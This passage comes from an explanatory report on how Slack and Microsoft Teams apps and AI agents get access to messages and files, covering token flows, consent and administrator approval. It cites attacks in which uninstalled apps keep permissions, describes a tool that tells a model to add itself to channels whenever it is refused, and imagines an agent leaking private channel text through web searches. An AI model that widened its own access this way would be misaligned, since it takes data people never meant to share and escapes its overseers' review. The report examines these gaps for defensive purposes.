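A developer can register a bot in an environment that Microsoft manages or in their own account with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's *Bot Locations* recommends the managed environment for most bots, but only a bot registered in Azure can sign users in. If the developer moves a bot to Azure later, its client ID and secret stay the same, because they belong to the Entra registration.

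The manifest links the other two records. In the sample manifest in OpenClaw's *Microsoft Teams manifest and permissions*, the client ID appears twice, once to identify the bot and once to identify the Entra registration, and both entries must match the ID in the bot registration. The manifest also has a list called "scopes", which is confusing for anyone who knows Slack because it lists the places where people can use the bot (one-on-one chats, group chats and teams), not permissions. Since January 2026, a manifest can also refer to an agent with its own Entra identity.

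The app registration belongs to the developer's tenant. When another organisation starts using the app, that organisation's tenant gets its own record of the app, called an enterprise application, which lists the permissions the organisation has granted.

### What a user sees at installation

Someone installing a Teams app mainly sees what its bot can do in conversations. Tettra, which makes company knowledge base software, publishes a typical list. Its app can receive messages people send it, send messages and notifications, see a team's name, channels and members, and use the members' email addresses to contact them.

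A bot gets most of these abilities automatically. Microsoft's *Understand the permissions of and the information accessed by Teams apps* explains that they come with the bot feature and that installing the app implies consent to them. When somebody adds a bot to a team, it can:

- receive messages that mention it, and reply to them
- list the team's channels
- see members' names and email addresses
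- send direct messages to members who have never used it
- learn when people join or leave the team

This is a fixed bundle, like Slack's old *bot* scope, although it lets the bot read much less. A timesheet reminder bot in Teams, for example, would get the member list even if it didn't need it.

The installation screen does not show all the data an app may later ask to access. Chen and colleagues found that it showed only the abilities declared in the manifest, and that the app had to request Entra permissions separately afterwards. Degreed, which makes workplace training software, describes the same sequence for its own app. Users can install and open the app without seeing a request for calendar access, which Microsoft shows only when the app first needs to read or write to the calendar.

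Some users never see a permission request because an administrator has already consented for everyone. Administrators have a more complete view in the Teams admin centre, which lists an app's Entra permissions alongside those in its manifest and lets them download the list.

### Whose rights limit the app

Apps fetch Microsoft 365 data through Microsoft Graph, a single interface to messages, files, calendars and the directory. Most Graph permission names have three parts: the kind of data, the action and how far the permission extends. *Files.Read.All*, for example, covers reading all files, but what "all" includes depends on whether it is granted as a delegated or an application permission.

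A delegated permission lets an app act for a signed-in user. In Microsoft's example, an app with the delegated form of *Files.Read.All* acts for a user called Tom. The app can read every file that Tom can open, including his own, those that colleagues have shared with him and those he can see because he belongs to a team, but no others.

An application permission lets the app act as itself, with no user signed in. An app with *Files.Read.All* as an application permission can read any file in the organisation.

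If G is everything the app's permission covers and U is everything the signed-in user can reach, the app's effective access is:

delegated permission: G ∩ U

application permission: G

With a delegated permission, the app can reach only what both its granted permissions and the signed-in user's own rights allow. Wan and colleagues found the same limit in office add-ons. With an application permission, the app acts without a signed-in user, so no user's rights limit what it can reach.

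An administrator can approve a delegated permission for everyone in a firm, so that each person doesn't have to answer a consent prompt. This approval doesn't let the app read the whole firm's data at once, because each request still uses one person's token and Graph still applies that person's rights.

A delegated permission can still give an app a lot of access. If a director who belongs to nearly every team signs in, the app can read nearly every team's messages while acting for the director. If all 120 people sign in, the app's server can reach everything that at least one of them can see, as with a Slack app that collects 120 user tokens.

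Application permissions suit work that has no particular user, such as a nightly backup. The app's server sends Entra its client ID and secret and gets a token in return. Anyone who steals the secret can use it to get new tokens until somebody replaces it. If the app has only delegated permissions, the thief also needs a token from a user.

Only an administrator can consent to an application permission, but developers may still prefer one because the app can work without anyone signing in. PagerDuty's *Microsoft Teams Permission Changelog* records that the company added six application permissions in September 2024 as part of a move away from delegated ones. In October it added another, *ChatMessage.Read.All*, so that its AI features could use chat messages to write status updates and incident summaries. This permission is optional and applies to customers who choose those features.

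### One permission in two forms

The difference is clearest with *ChannelMessage.Read.All*, which covers messages in Teams channels. Suppose the firm with 120 members used Teams instead of Slack. Everyone belongs to one team with a standard channel called General, and Ana and Ben have a private channel called Reorg. The note-taking app could then read:

| Channel | Delegated, Carl signed in | Delegated, Ana signed in | Application |
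|---|---|---|---|
| General | yes | yes | yes |
| Reorg | no | yes | yes |
| Channels in other teams | those Carl can open | those Ana can open | all of them |

ScreenCloud's *Microsoft Teams*, a help page for an app that shows channel messages on office screens, describes a delegated permission that lets the app read messages on behalf of the signed-in user. The app can read only what that user can, but Microsoft still requires an administrator's consent because it treats channel messages as sensitive.

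In Slack, an app with *groups:history* can't read #reorg until Ana or Ben adds its bot. The application permission in Teams has no such membership check, so an administrator's consent is enough for the app to read Reorg, without any action by Ana or Ben. OpenClaw's guide tells administrators to grant this permission if they want the agent to read a channel's history. An administrator who wants it to catch up on one channel would therefore give it access to every channel in the tenant. Microsoft also offers resource-specific consent, which limits a permission to the team or chat where the app is installed.

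The permission has the same name in its delegated and application forms, so a reviewer has to check the form as well as the name, as with *chat:write* in Slack. *Azure Web App Permissions for Microsoft Office 365 Teams*, from the security company Netskope, lists the permissions Netskope's product needs. It describes *ChannelMessage.Read.All* as "Read all channel messages", which could refer to either form. Its description of *Chat.Read.All*, which covers one-on-one and group chats, ends with "without a signed-in user", so it must be an application permission.

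### How a bot exchanges a user's token

By default, a Teams bot can't act on behalf of the people who message it. Each message identifies its sender to the bot but doesn't give it the sender's access to files or channels. To use that access, the bot needs a Microsoft Graph token issued for the sender, which it can get through the on-behalf-of flow.

Suppose an administrator has consented to the delegated *ChannelMessage.Read.All* permission for the note-taking app. Carl opens a one-on-one chat with the app's bot and asks what people in the General channel have said about timesheets.

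1. The bot checks whether Microsoft's token store already holds a token for Carl. It doesn't, so the bot sends a sign-in request to the Teams program on Carl's computer.
2. Carl has already signed in to Teams, so the program can get a token from Entra without asking for his password. If the app still needed consent that Carl could give, Teams would ask him for it now.
3. Teams passes this first token to the bot. It identifies Carl, and Entra has addressed it to the note-taking app.
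4. The bot's side sends Entra the first token, the app's client ID and secret, and the name of the permission it wants to use. A field in the request is set to "on_behalf_of". Microsoft's token service can make this request for the developer.
5. Entra checks the app's secret and Carl's token, including whether the token was meant for this app. It then issues a second token, addressed to Graph.
6. The app's server attaches the second token to its request for the messages in General. Graph returns them because Carl can read that channel. If the server asked for the messages in Reorg, Graph would refuse.

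The first token doesn't work with Graph directly, though developers sometimes expect it to. Oracle (2025) warns people who connect its digital assistant to Teams that they have to exchange the token first. This protects Carl because, as with Slack's installation code, somebody who intercepts the first token can't exchange it without the app's secret.

The second token carries only delegated permissions, even if the app also has application permissions. Microsoft designed the flow this way so that users can't use an app to reach data they couldn't reach themselves. But this protection works only if the app uses Carl's token. An app with both kinds of permission can also request its own token and use that to answer Carl's question. The app's own token doesn't identify Carl, so Graph can't apply his access limits, and the developer's code has to enforce them.

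In Microsoft's sample response, the second token lasts 3,269 seconds, or about 54 minutes. The phrase "signed-in user" is slightly misleading, because the app can also ask for a refresh token, which lets it get new access tokens and keep acting for Carl after he has closed Teams.

An organisation's security rules can interrupt the exchange. If they require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, before anyone reaches Graph, Entra returns an error instead of a token. The bot can't supply that proof for Carl, so it has to pass the request back to him.

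For single sign-on, Microsoft's *SSO Setup* says the developer must define a permission called *access_as_user* in the Entra registration and authorise the Teams desktop and web programs to use it. The address that identifies the app must also be the same in the Entra registration, the bot registration and the manifest. According to Microsoft's *SSO Troubleshooting*, many sign-in failures are silent, and the user gets no result. The most common cause is that nobody has installed the app for that user or group chat.

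### Signing in from a group chat

Until late 2025, this kind of sign-in worked only in one-on-one chats. Microsoft's *Agent and bot support for Entra authentication in group chats* (2025) announced support for group chats, with a worldwide release from 3 to 6 November. Microsoft turned the feature on by default, so administrators didn't have to approve it.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl have a group chat with the note-taking bot, and Ana asks it to find a file. If she hasn't installed the app for herself or consented to its permissions, Teams sends her a message, visible only to her, with a request to install the app. The message also opens the consent prompt. Once she has installed the app and consented, the app can get a token for her.

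Ana's consent doesn't give the bot access to Ben's files. If Ben asks the next question, the app needs a token for him. Teams prompts him privately if he hasn't been through the same steps. After all three have consented, the app can act for any of them, so its code has to match each question to the person who asked it. Everyone in the chat can read the bot's answers, including any drawn from a file that only Ana can open.

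The change didn't extend to channels, where Microsoft doesn't support this form of sign-in for bots. A developer whose bot works mainly in channels therefore has one more reason to ask for application permissions.

### Removing an app without removing its permissions

When somebody removes an app from Teams, the bot leaves the conversation and loses the abilities it got at installation. Its Graph permissions are recorded in Entra, and removing the app from Teams doesn't necessarily affect them.

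In a 2022 study, Chen and colleagues found that uninstalling a Teams app left its delegated Graph permissions intact, so the app could continue to send messages as the user who had removed it. Slack had a smaller version of the problem, because it still sent messages that an app had scheduled before being uninstalled.

Microsoft's system most likely still separates removing an app from revoking its permissions. Microsoft's *Grant and manage consent to Teams app permissions* sends administrators to the Entra admin centre to revoke an app's Graph permissions, and doesn't suggest removing the app from Teams instead. *How to revoke Admin Consent*, from the software company CyberTwice, warns customers that an administrator's consent for its CyberGate app may remain after they remove the app. These cleanup instructions are weaker evidence than a repeat of the 2022 experiment, but they would make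 little sense if removing an app always cleared its permissions.

Who can revoke a permission depends on who granted it. In *Recommended approach for revoking permissions on uninstall (delegated permissions)* (2025), a thread on Microsoft's support forum, the volunteer moderator Vasil Michev explains that users can revoke their own consent through Microsoft's My Apps page. They can't revoke consent that an administrator gave. If Ana stops trusting the note-taking app, she can remove it from her chats, but she may need an administrator to end its access to her data.

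Application permissions are the most serious case. The app's server needs only the app's client ID and secret to get a token, so it could still read General and Reorg even if the firm removed the bot from every conversation. CyberTwice advises administrators to delete the enterprise application in Entra, which revokes all the consent the organisation has given the app.

### Slack's tokens and their nearest Microsoft equivalents

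Chen and colleagues matched the abilities in a Teams manifest to Slack's bot scopes, and Graph's OAuth permissions to Slack's user scopes. The comparison works for a bot that chats and sometimes acts for a user, but it omits application permissions, which let an app read data through Graph under its own identity.

| In Slack | Nearest Microsoft equivalent | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bot token, used to chat | the bot's own credentials and the abilities it gets at installation | Slack developers choose each scope, while a Teams bot gets a fixed bundle |
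| Bot token, used to read channel history | an application permission in Graph | a Slack bot must be in the channel, while *ChannelMessage.Read.All* covers every channel in the tenant |
| User token | a Graph token for one user, with delegated permissions | a Slack user token doesn't expire by default, while a Graph access token lasts about an hour and an administrator can consent for everyone |

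The second row has the worst match. An application permission in Graph could expose every private channel in the firm, whereas an administrator used to Slack might assume that an app acting as itself can read only the channels it has been added to. Resource-specific consent is closer to a Slack bot's access because it depends on where the app is installed.

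## Channel membership as the limit of what an app can read

An app's scopes or permissions determine which kinds of conversation it can read, and the runtime check limits it to particular conversations of those kinds. A Slack bot can read the channels it belongs to. A Teams bot in a channel or group chat receives only the messages that mention it, unless someone there has allowed it to receive the rest.

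### Which Slack channels a bot can read

A Slack bot must be in a channel to read it, even if the channel is public. Slack confirms this in its explanation of the "not_in_channel" error: "Only user tokens can access public channels they are not in."

A newly installed bot isn't in any channel. Practicalli's *Slack API Methods*, an independent guide for developers, tells them to add the bot by typing "/invite" in a channel.

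The same limit applies to the events that notify an app of new messages. Ussery explains that a bot gets them from the channels somebody has added it to. Slack's search for agents is an exception, since it can return results regardless of the bot's channel membership.

An app with a user token gets the events that its user can "see", in Slack's wording. If Ana authorises an app to read her private channels, Slack can send it every new message in #reorg, even if nobody has added the app's bot to that channel.

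Even before it is invited to a public channel, a Slack bot with the `channels:read` scope can list the channel, look up its members, and learn when people join or leave. It can also read the channel's topic and purpose, which people often write without thinking of them as content.

### Joining or posting without an invitation

A bot with the *channels:join* scope can use Slack's *conversations.join* method to add itself to a channel without an invitation. Tightknit's *Slack Scopes & Permissions* gives a typical reason for requesting the scope. When an administrator turns on Tightknit's community features for a channel, the company's bot has to be in that channel to respond to what happens there.

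Other products use the method more freely. The support software Plain has a command, *bulkJoinSlackChannels*, that makes its bot join every channel it has access to. MCPBundles, which supplies Slack tools to language models, includes a tool for joining public channels and instructs the model to call it whenever a request returns "not_in_channel". An agent with that tool can then join the channel and retry the request.

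This removes most of the difference between a bot and a user token in public channels. If P is all the public channels, B the conversations the bot belongs to and A the private conversations Ana belongs to, then with the necessary history scopes each can reach:

bot: B

bot that can add itself to channels: P ∪ B

Ana's user token: P ∪ A

The bot still has to join each public channel before reading it, so it appears in the channel's member list. It can't add itself to #reorg, because that channel is private.

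Slack's `chat:write.public` scope is much less powerful because it covers only posting. A bot could use it to post the timesheet reminder in another public channel that it hasn't joined, but it would have to join to fetch people's replies.

### How far back an invited bot can read

When Ana added the note-taking app to #reorg, it could read what Ben had written there before it joined. How far back an app can read depends on the firm's Slack plan. According to Slack's *Updates to message and file history on free workspaces*, free workspaces can access the past 90 days of messages, and Slack deletes anything more than a year old. A firm on a paid plan chooses how long to keep messages and can keep all of them.

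People have more control when they add a colleague to a direct message. Slack's *Add people to a direct message* explains that what the colleague sees depends on the conversation history they include. When an app fetches a channel's history, it can limit its own request with a start date, but Ana can't set one for it.

Slack's rate limits affect how quickly an app can copy a channel. Suppose #reorg contains 6,000 messages, not counting replies in threads. A Marketplace app, or one the firm built for itself, can make at least 50 requests a minute. Slack recommends fetching no more than 200 messages per request. At 200 per request, the app needs 30 requests and can finish in under a minute.

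Since 29 May 2025, Slack has limited new commercial apps outside the Marketplace to one request a minute, with at most 15 messages per request. Such an app would need six hours and 40 minutes to copy #reorg. The limit makes it hard to copy hundreds of busy channels, but an app could still copy one overnight. Installations that existed before the change are exempt.

### The mention rule in Teams

Teams is more restrictive by default. In a channel or group chat, a bot receives only messages that mention it directly. It doesn't receive a reply to one of its own messages unless the reply mentions it again, and mentioning the whole team or channel isn't enough.

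If someone writes "@helper, what did we decide?" in the General channel, the bot receives the question but none of the discussion before it. This protects the people in that discussion, because each of them chooses which messages to send to the bot. Microsoft warns administrators that whatever a bot receives leaves the corporate network.

The mention rule suits a bot that answers simple commands, but an agent asked about a decision needs to read the conversation in which people made it. Microsoft therefore allows exceptions to the rule for one team or chat at a time.

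### Resource-specific consent

Resource-specific consent lets people give an app access to one team, chat or meeting without giving it access to the rest of the tenant. In Microsoft's example, somebody who owns two teams lets an app use team A's data but not team B's.

The developer lists the permissions in the app's manifest. *ChannelMessage.Read.Group* covers the messages in one team's channels, and *ChatMessage.Read.Chat* covers those in one chat. *ChannelMessage.Read.All*, which differs from the first only in its ending, covers every channel in the tenant when granted as an application permission. The two narrower permissions let the app work with no user signed in, so its access doesn't depend on who asks it a question.

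Microsoft released this form of consent for Graph in November 2020, with 14 permissions that a team's owner could grant. In *Announcing general availability of Microsoft Teams Resource-specific consent and read channel messages*, Kramer (2020) explained that developers wanted to read messages "without needing to beg an admin for access to the entire tenant".

Microsoft later applied the same permissions to the messages that Teams delivers to bots. Bots could already receive all messages in standard channels, and Microsoft extended this to chats in March 2023, according to a notice reproduced by the IT news site Petri. In chats, the change takes effect only when somebody installs or reinstalls the app. The bot then receives everything people write there, whether or not they mention it.

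A developer who wants only messages that mention the app can discard the rest, and Microsoft's *Receive all messages for bots and agents* provides sample code for this. The code runs on the developer's server, after Teams has delivered the messages. The people in the chat can't check whether the app discards them.

#### Who can agree to it

Microsoft's documentation isn't consistent about who can grant these permissions. One table in its guide to resource-specific consent gives this answer for apps that act with no user signed in:

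| Where the app will read | Who can consent |
|---|---|
| A team | a team owner or member |
| A chat | a member of the chat |
| A meeting | the organiser or a presenter |

Elsewhere the same guide says that only "resource owners" can give this kind of consent, which would exclude ordinary team members. A firm that wants only team owners to decide should check its settings. By default, Microsoft allows resource-specific consent for every app that the organisation hasn't blocked, but administrators can restrict it or turn it off.

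This default seems inconsistent with a newer rule. Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) describes a default policy under which people now need an administrator's approval to let a third-party app read their Teams chats on their behalf. But under the default settings for resource-specific consent, Ana could add an unblocked app to a group chat and let it read everyone's messages there.

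The narrower permission is easier to withdraw. Members of a chat can end the app's access by uninstalling it there, according to another Microsoft notice on Petri. An app's tenant-wide Graph permissions can remain after somebody removes it from Teams.

#### Old messages and the rule against bulk extraction

Resource-specific consent also covers messages already in a channel. Kramer writes that it lets an app fetch a channel's messages and replies through Graph. Microsoft doesn't mention a cut-off at the installation date, so an app can most likely read messages posted before it was installed, as it can in Slack.

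OpenClaw requests *ChannelMessage.Read.All* instead because its guide treats resource-specific consent as only a way to receive live messages. OpenClaw may work that way, but Microsoft's platform doesn't require tenant-wide access to read a channel's history. An administrator who gets such a request can reasonably ask the developer to use the narrower permission.

Microsoft's guidance could also lead developers to the wrong permission. On its page about receiving all messages, Microsoft suggests resource-specific consent for an agent that manages a channel's content, but lists *ChannelMessage.Read.All* among the permissions for the job. Under Microsoft's naming rule, a resource-specific permission for a team has to end in *.Group*, which this one does not.

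Microsoft also has a rule against using these permissions for bulk extraction. Its wording is strangely mild (the permissions "need not be used by bots to extract large amounts of customer data"), but it is one of the conditions for approval in the Teams Store, where developers must also explain how their app uses the data it reads. An app that a firm builds and uploads for itself doesn't need a Store listing.

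Graph has a single request that fetches messages from all of a team's channels, but Microsoft accepts only the tenant-wide permission for it. An app with resource-specific consent can still fetch the messages one channel at a time.

### Private and shared channels in Teams

For a long time, private and shared channels in Teams supported only a limited set of tabs. Microsoft began the general release of other apps, including bots, in shared channels in January 2026, and announced in July that they were also available in private channels.

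Installing an app in a team makes it available in the team's standard channels, but somebody has to add it to each private or shared channel separately. Channel owners can control who can add apps. The developer must also declare in the manifest that the app supports these channels. In August 2026 Microsoft announced a list in the Teams admin centre to help firms find in-house apps that don't support them.

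Microsoft's *Apps for shared and private channels* states that an app's requests for a private channel's data fail with an error if the app is in the team but not in the channel. For an app acting under resource-specific consent, a private channel therefore works much like one in Slack.

An app's access to live messages is more limited. *Teams Bot* (Jesus GL, 2026), a March thread on Microsoft's support forum, describes a bot with the *ChannelMessage.Read.Group* permission. The bot received every message in standard channels. In a private channel, it could fetch the messages, but Teams delivered only those that mentioned it. When the developer tried to subscribe to the rest, Graph rejected the request.

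A moderator from Microsoft confirmed that this was deliberate. The moderator tentatively explained that Graph checks a request for messages when the app makes it, but uses a separate, stricter system to send out new ones. To receive live messages from every type of channel, the bot would need the tenant-wide permission, an administrator's consent and a separate application to Microsoft.

On the same day, deepak_nayak (2026) reported the same gap for shared channels in *Bot not receiving message events in shared channels (RSC)*. A Microsoft employee wrote there that Graph subscriptions didn't work either, which conflicts with the moderator's answer. But Jesus GL had found no problem with the tenant-wide permission, so the moderator is probably right. Microsoft's July notice doesn't mention any change to these limits, and the gap most likely remains.

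The employee advised developers to ask Graph for new messages every 60 seconds. An app can make 60 such requests a minute in each tenant, enough to check 60 channels at that rate. The gap does little for privacy, because the bot can still read everything in the private channel about a minute later. It may do harm, because a developer who needs instant delivery from one private channel has a reason to ask for access to every channel in the tenant.

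### What each app can read in the example firm

Suppose the firm with 120 members also has a public channel, #sales, which neither Ana nor the note-taking bot has joined. The bot is already in #general and has all the scopes it needs, but not permission to add itself to channels. If the firm used Teams instead, General and Sales would be standard channels in a team that includes everyone, and Reorg would be a private channel. The note-taking app could then read:

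| App's access | General | Sales | Reorg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack bot before Ana invites it to #reorg | everything | nothing | nothing |
| Slack bot after Ana invites it to #reorg | everything | nothing | everything, including older messages |
| Slack app with Ana's user token | everything | everything | everything |
| Teams bot in the team, without the extra consent | messages that mention it | messages that mention it | nothing until somebody adds it, then messages that mention it |
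| Teams bot in the team, with the extra consent | everything | everything | nothing until somebody adds it, then everything on request |

Slack users add a bot to individual channels, so its access to #general doesn't extend to #sales. In Teams, a single consent covers all the standard channels in the team. This difference matters little for a team of eight people working on one project, but in a team that includes the whole firm, one member could give an app access to every standard channel.

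### How well membership works as a boundary

Membership has a clear advantage over a list of scopes because ordinary people can see and change it. Ben can look at the members of #reorg, notice the note-taking bot and ask Ana to remove it. He doesn't need to know what *groups:history* means. Once she does, Slack refuses the bot's next request because the runtime check uses the current list of members.

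According to OpenClaw's *Slack events and operations*, its agent by default posts an introduction when it joins a Slack channel, based partly on recent messages there. People in the channel can tell from the introduction that the agent has already read some of those messages.

A channel's member list shows an app only if the app has a bot in the channel. If Ana has authorised an app to read #reorg with her user token, Ben sees Ana on the list but not the app. He can therefore use the list to confirm that a bot is present, but not that no software is reading the channel. The list doesn't show what happens to messages after an app has read them. Apps can also leak data through link previews.

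Invitations raise a different problem, because Ana can expose Ben's messages to the bot without his agreement. Ben has always had to trust Ana, since she could already copy his messages and send them to anyone. But copying by hand takes effort and usually involves a few messages that she has chosen. A bot can copy 6,000 messages in under a minute and continue to collect new ones, and Ana may not have considered most of them when she typed "/invite".

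A bot's channel membership, like a scope, doesn't expire and isn't limited to one subject. If Ana invited the bot to #reorg to take notes on the reorganisation's timetable, it can still read the channel two months later, when she and Ben are discussing which colleagues might lose their jobs. Removing the bot then would stop it from reading new messages but wouldn't delete the copies already on the developer's server.

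Membership protects messages least in public channels. Fifteen people who talk in #sales every day may write as if only they were reading, although any of the firm's full members could open the channel. In practice, few colleagues read years of other people's discussions. A bot that joins every public channel can read all of them, and an agent can use a remark from 2022 to answer a question today. This breaks no access rule, but the people who wrote the messages relied on hardly anyone else reading them.

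Access can be even harder to judge when a channel connects two organisations, because Slack allows one workspace to treat the channel as private while the other treats it as public. If Ana's firm shared a private channel with a client and the client made it public on its side, any full member of the client's workspace could open it. An app with the *channels:join* scope in that workspace might be able to add itself, even though Ana's colleagues think the channel is closed.

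Teams developers face a similar problem when an app belongs to several channels. Microsoft advises them to keep data within the channel it came from and not to include private channel data in team-wide reports without explicit authorisation. The membership check doesn't enforce this advice, although some newer agents also tie their memory and tools to the channel.

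## Administrator approval of apps and agents

A bot can be invited to a Slack channel only after someone has installed its app in the workspace. Any member can install an app unless the organization has turned on administrator approval. In Teams, permission to use an app is separate from permission for the app to fetch data through Microsoft Graph.

### Who can install an app in Slack

The open default that Chen and colleagues found in 2022 still applies in Slack. According to Slack's *Manage app approval for your workspace*, members can install apps without a workspace owner's approval. Every plan includes an approval system, but an owner has to turn it on.

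By default, a Slack member can find a note-taking app, accept its list of scopes and have it running in the workspace a minute later, without administrator approval. An administrator who thinks to check can find out afterwards from Slack's page of installed apps, which shows who installed each app and what information it can access. According to Slack's guidance, owners and administrators can also filter the list by type of access.

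Owners can also choose a milder restriction that limits members to apps from the Slack Marketplace. This would stop Carl from installing a commercial app that Slack hasn't reviewed, but according to Slack's *Manage app settings and permissions*, it would still let him create and install his own app. This is a large gap for agents, because someone who connects a general-purpose agent such as OpenClaw to Slack typically registers a new app for it in their own workspace.

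### A Slack app from request to use

Erin owns the firm's workspace and decides to turn approval on. In the app management settings she ticks "Only allow pre-approved apps", and then a second box that lets members request other apps. Without the second box, Carl could use only the apps that she had already chosen. His request for the note-taking app now goes through these steps:

1. Carl requests the app. Erin can require a comment with each request, so he writes that he wants notes of sales calls.
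2. Slack sends the request to the workspace owners and to any app managers, the members whom the owners have appointed to help with reviews.
3. Erin sees the app's name, Carl's name, his comment and the list of scopes. If the developer has marked some scopes as optional, she chooses which of them to allow.
4. She approves the app or restricts it. If she restricts it, nobody in the workspace can install it or request it again.
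5. Once she has approved it, Carl installs the app and people start adding its bot to channels.

Carl requested the bot to take notes on sales calls, but Slack's *Manage app requests for your workspace* explains that Erin's approval covers every member of the workspace. If the approved scopes include *groups:history*, Ana can add the same bot to #reorg the next day without further approval from Erin.

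Erin can also approve an app without meaning to. When an owner, administrator or app manager installs an app, Slack treats it as pre-approved, so an app she installs just to try out becomes available to her colleagues.

Owners can automate part of the review with rules that approve, restrict or dismiss requests, or flag them for a person to look at. This saves time on routine requests, but when a rule approves an app, it does so before anyone has read Carl's comment.

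Restricting an app doesn't remove it. People who installed it before the restriction can keep using it until an administrator uninstalls it. An owner who turns on approval after several years of open installation therefore has to review the existing apps too.

### Approval across a whole organisation

Large Slack customers can group workspaces into an Enterprise organisation, which has its own owners and administrators above those of each workspace. If an organisation owner sets an app management policy, Slack automatically turns on app approval in the organisation's workspaces. Erin could then no longer choose open installation for her workspace.

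Slack sends some requests to the organisation's owners and administrators instead of a workspace administrator, such as when an app requested for the organisation changes its scopes. A central review saves each workspace from repeating the same work, and a large company is more likely to have a security specialist at the organisation level than in every workspace. However, the central reviewer may not know that a channel such as #reorg exists or what people discuss there.

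### When a Slack app asks for more

Six months later, the developer of the note-taking app adds a feature that reads spreadsheets, which requires the *files:read* scope. Members may have to request the app again, even though the firm already has it, so that Erin or an app manager can review the new scope. If the reviewer refuses, members can keep using the existing version but can't install or use the updated one.

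This part of the system works well because Erin can refuse the extra access without taking away a tool people already depend on, and the developer can't widen the app's access just by changing its settings.

But the review covers only new scopes. Slack points out that a developer can add steps and workflows to an in-house app after approval, and that these use the scopes the app already has. If Erin approved such an app to post timesheet reminders in #general, a colleague could later build a workflow that uses the same permission to post something quite different.

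### Two decisions for a Teams app

Chen and colleagues found the same open default in Teams, although administrators could restrict it. In the Teams admin centre, an administrator can make an app available to everyone, to chosen users or groups, or to nobody. Slack's workspace approval is less selective. If the firm used Teams, it could give the note-taking app to the 15 people in sales and withhold it from the other 105.

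This first decision controls who can use the app, but not how much data the app can reach. If the app has the application permission *ChannelMessage.Read.All*, it can read every channel in the tenant, however few people have the app. A different administrator may have to make that second decision:

| Decision | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether people can use the app in Teams, and which people | a Teams administrator |
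| Whether the app gets delegated Graph permissions for the whole firm | a Cloud Application Administrator or Application Administrator |
| Whether the app gets application permissions in Graph | a Privileged Role Administrator or Global Administrator |

Microsoft lists most of these consent roles among the requirements for setting up agents. One person may hold all of these roles in a firm of 120 people, but in a larger company the Teams administrator may allow an app and then have to ask a colleague in another department about its data.

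The second decision has become stricter since 2022 because Microsoft's newer default policy requires administrator approval for third-party access to people's Teams chats. Resource-specific consent remains a separate way to grant access.

Suppose the Teams administrator makes the note-taking app available to sales, and Carl installs it. The bot can now answer when people mention it. The app then requests *ChannelMessage.Read.All* as an application permission, which Carl can't grant. If the Privileged Role Administrator refuses, the bot still works, but it can't use that permission to read the channels' history. The firm can therefore keep the app while refusing it the data, which is useful when a developer asks for more than the job seems to need.

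Microsoft keeps the same separation for agents. Its AI Administrators can create, change and delete agents and manage their credentials. Microsoft's *AI Admin RBAC updates* specifies that a Privileged Role Administrator or a Global Administrator must still approve any agent that needs application permissions in Graph. However, an AI Administrator who adds a new secret to an agent that already has such a permission may be able to use the agent's access without further approval.

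Microsoft also prevents any administrator from granting an agent certain high-risk permissions, including *Application.ReadWrite.All*, which would let the agent manage every application in the tenant.

### What an approval can establish

Erin can check who developed an app, what its privacy policy says and which permissions it requests. Slack advises reviewers to consider what information an app will be able to access and what it can do with that information. Erin can judge this fairly well from the list of scopes, but only for what happens inside Slack. The app runs on the developer's server, so she can't see how long it keeps the messages, who at the developer's company can read them or whether it uses them for anything besides writing notes.

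Slack and Microsoft nevertheless rely heavily on this review. When Chen and colleagues reported their attacks, both companies confirmed that the attacks worked but didn't classify them as security vulnerabilities. One reason was the assumption that "the workspace administrator will correctly manage app installations". That is hard to do without being able to inspect an app's code, and in a Slack workspace with the default settings, no administrator reviews the installation.

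An approval also ages. Slack asks for a new decision when an app's scopes change, but an agent can change in many other ways:

| What changes after Erin approves an agent | Does the change call for a new approval in Slack? |
|---|---|
| The agent needs another scope | usually |
| The developer rewrites the code on its server | no |
| The developer switches to a different language model | no |
| The developer rewrites the model's instructions | no |
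| The developer connects a tool outside Slack | no |
| A member adds the bot to another channel | no |

The fifth row is probably the most dangerous. Suppose Erin approves an agent in March that only summarises channels. In June the developer gives it a tool for searching the web. The scopes don't change, so Slack doesn't send Erin a new approval request. But the agent can now put a phrase from #reorg into a search query and send it to an outside company. Erin will learn of this only if the developer tells her or she keeps checking.

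Both older apps and agents can change after approval. Adding a function to a simple app often requires a new scope, so the change goes back to the administrator for review. An agent that already has every history scope can take on a new task without needing a new scope, so the firm gets fewer chances to review the agents with the widest access.

A firm can require notice of such changes in its contract with the developer. Neither Slack nor Teams can check that the developer complies.

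### Agents that employees make themselves

Employees now build many agents themselves, rather than asking to use an outside developer's app. Microsoft notes that employees can create agents through many of its products, including Copilot Studio, which requires little programming, and that these products can add identities to the firm's directory.

In an online discussion in March 2026, Microsoft (2026) told administrators that they could control who used agents, but that this control had no supported way to let people run agents without also letting them create agents. A participant asked whether Microsoft was developing one, since many organisations would like to train people before letting them build agents. Microsoft replied that it hadn't announced any such plans. It suggested limiting agents to particular users or groups, restricting how widely people could share them, and managing them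 through a central registry.

Microsoft has been stricter with some types of agent, such as the autopilots on Foundry, its developer platform. A developer publishes an autopilot's design, a tenant administrator approves it, and a manager then "hires" each instance (Microsoft, 2026). The manager, who is closer to the work, decides whether an instance is needed.

#### Automatic identities in Copilot Studio

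Copilot Studio now gives every new agent its own identity in Entra, and administrators can't opt out. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* points out that Microsoft's pages give two different start dates for this, May and July 2026. The software company Simform dates the first identities to May and the end of the opt-out to July, which would plausibly explain the difference.

Copilot Studio creates an identity for an agent in the firm's directory before the agent is published, so even an agent abandoned after ten minutes has a record there. This makes the directory a better guide to what people are building than a list of published agents. It omits agents made with Agent Builder, a simpler tool in Microsoft 365 Copilot, because they don't get these identities. Having an identity also doesn't mean that anyone has approved the agent.

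The records bring some work of their own:

- When somebody deletes an agent, its identity disappears as well, so KBY Technologies recommends exporting the audit trail first.
- The identities count towards the tenant's limit on directory entries, which is 50,000 by default and 300,000 for a tenant with a verified domain. According to Simform, Copilot Studio can't create new agents once the tenant reaches the limit.
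- Copilot Studio depends on an enterprise application that Microsoft added to the directory. An administrator who doesn't recognise it and disables it as a precaution will stop people from creating, copying or restoring agents.

Any Entra customer can view the identities of agents, including Carl's, but needs extra licences to apply Microsoft's conditional access policies to them. These policies set the conditions under which an account may sign in.

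#### The registry in Agent 365

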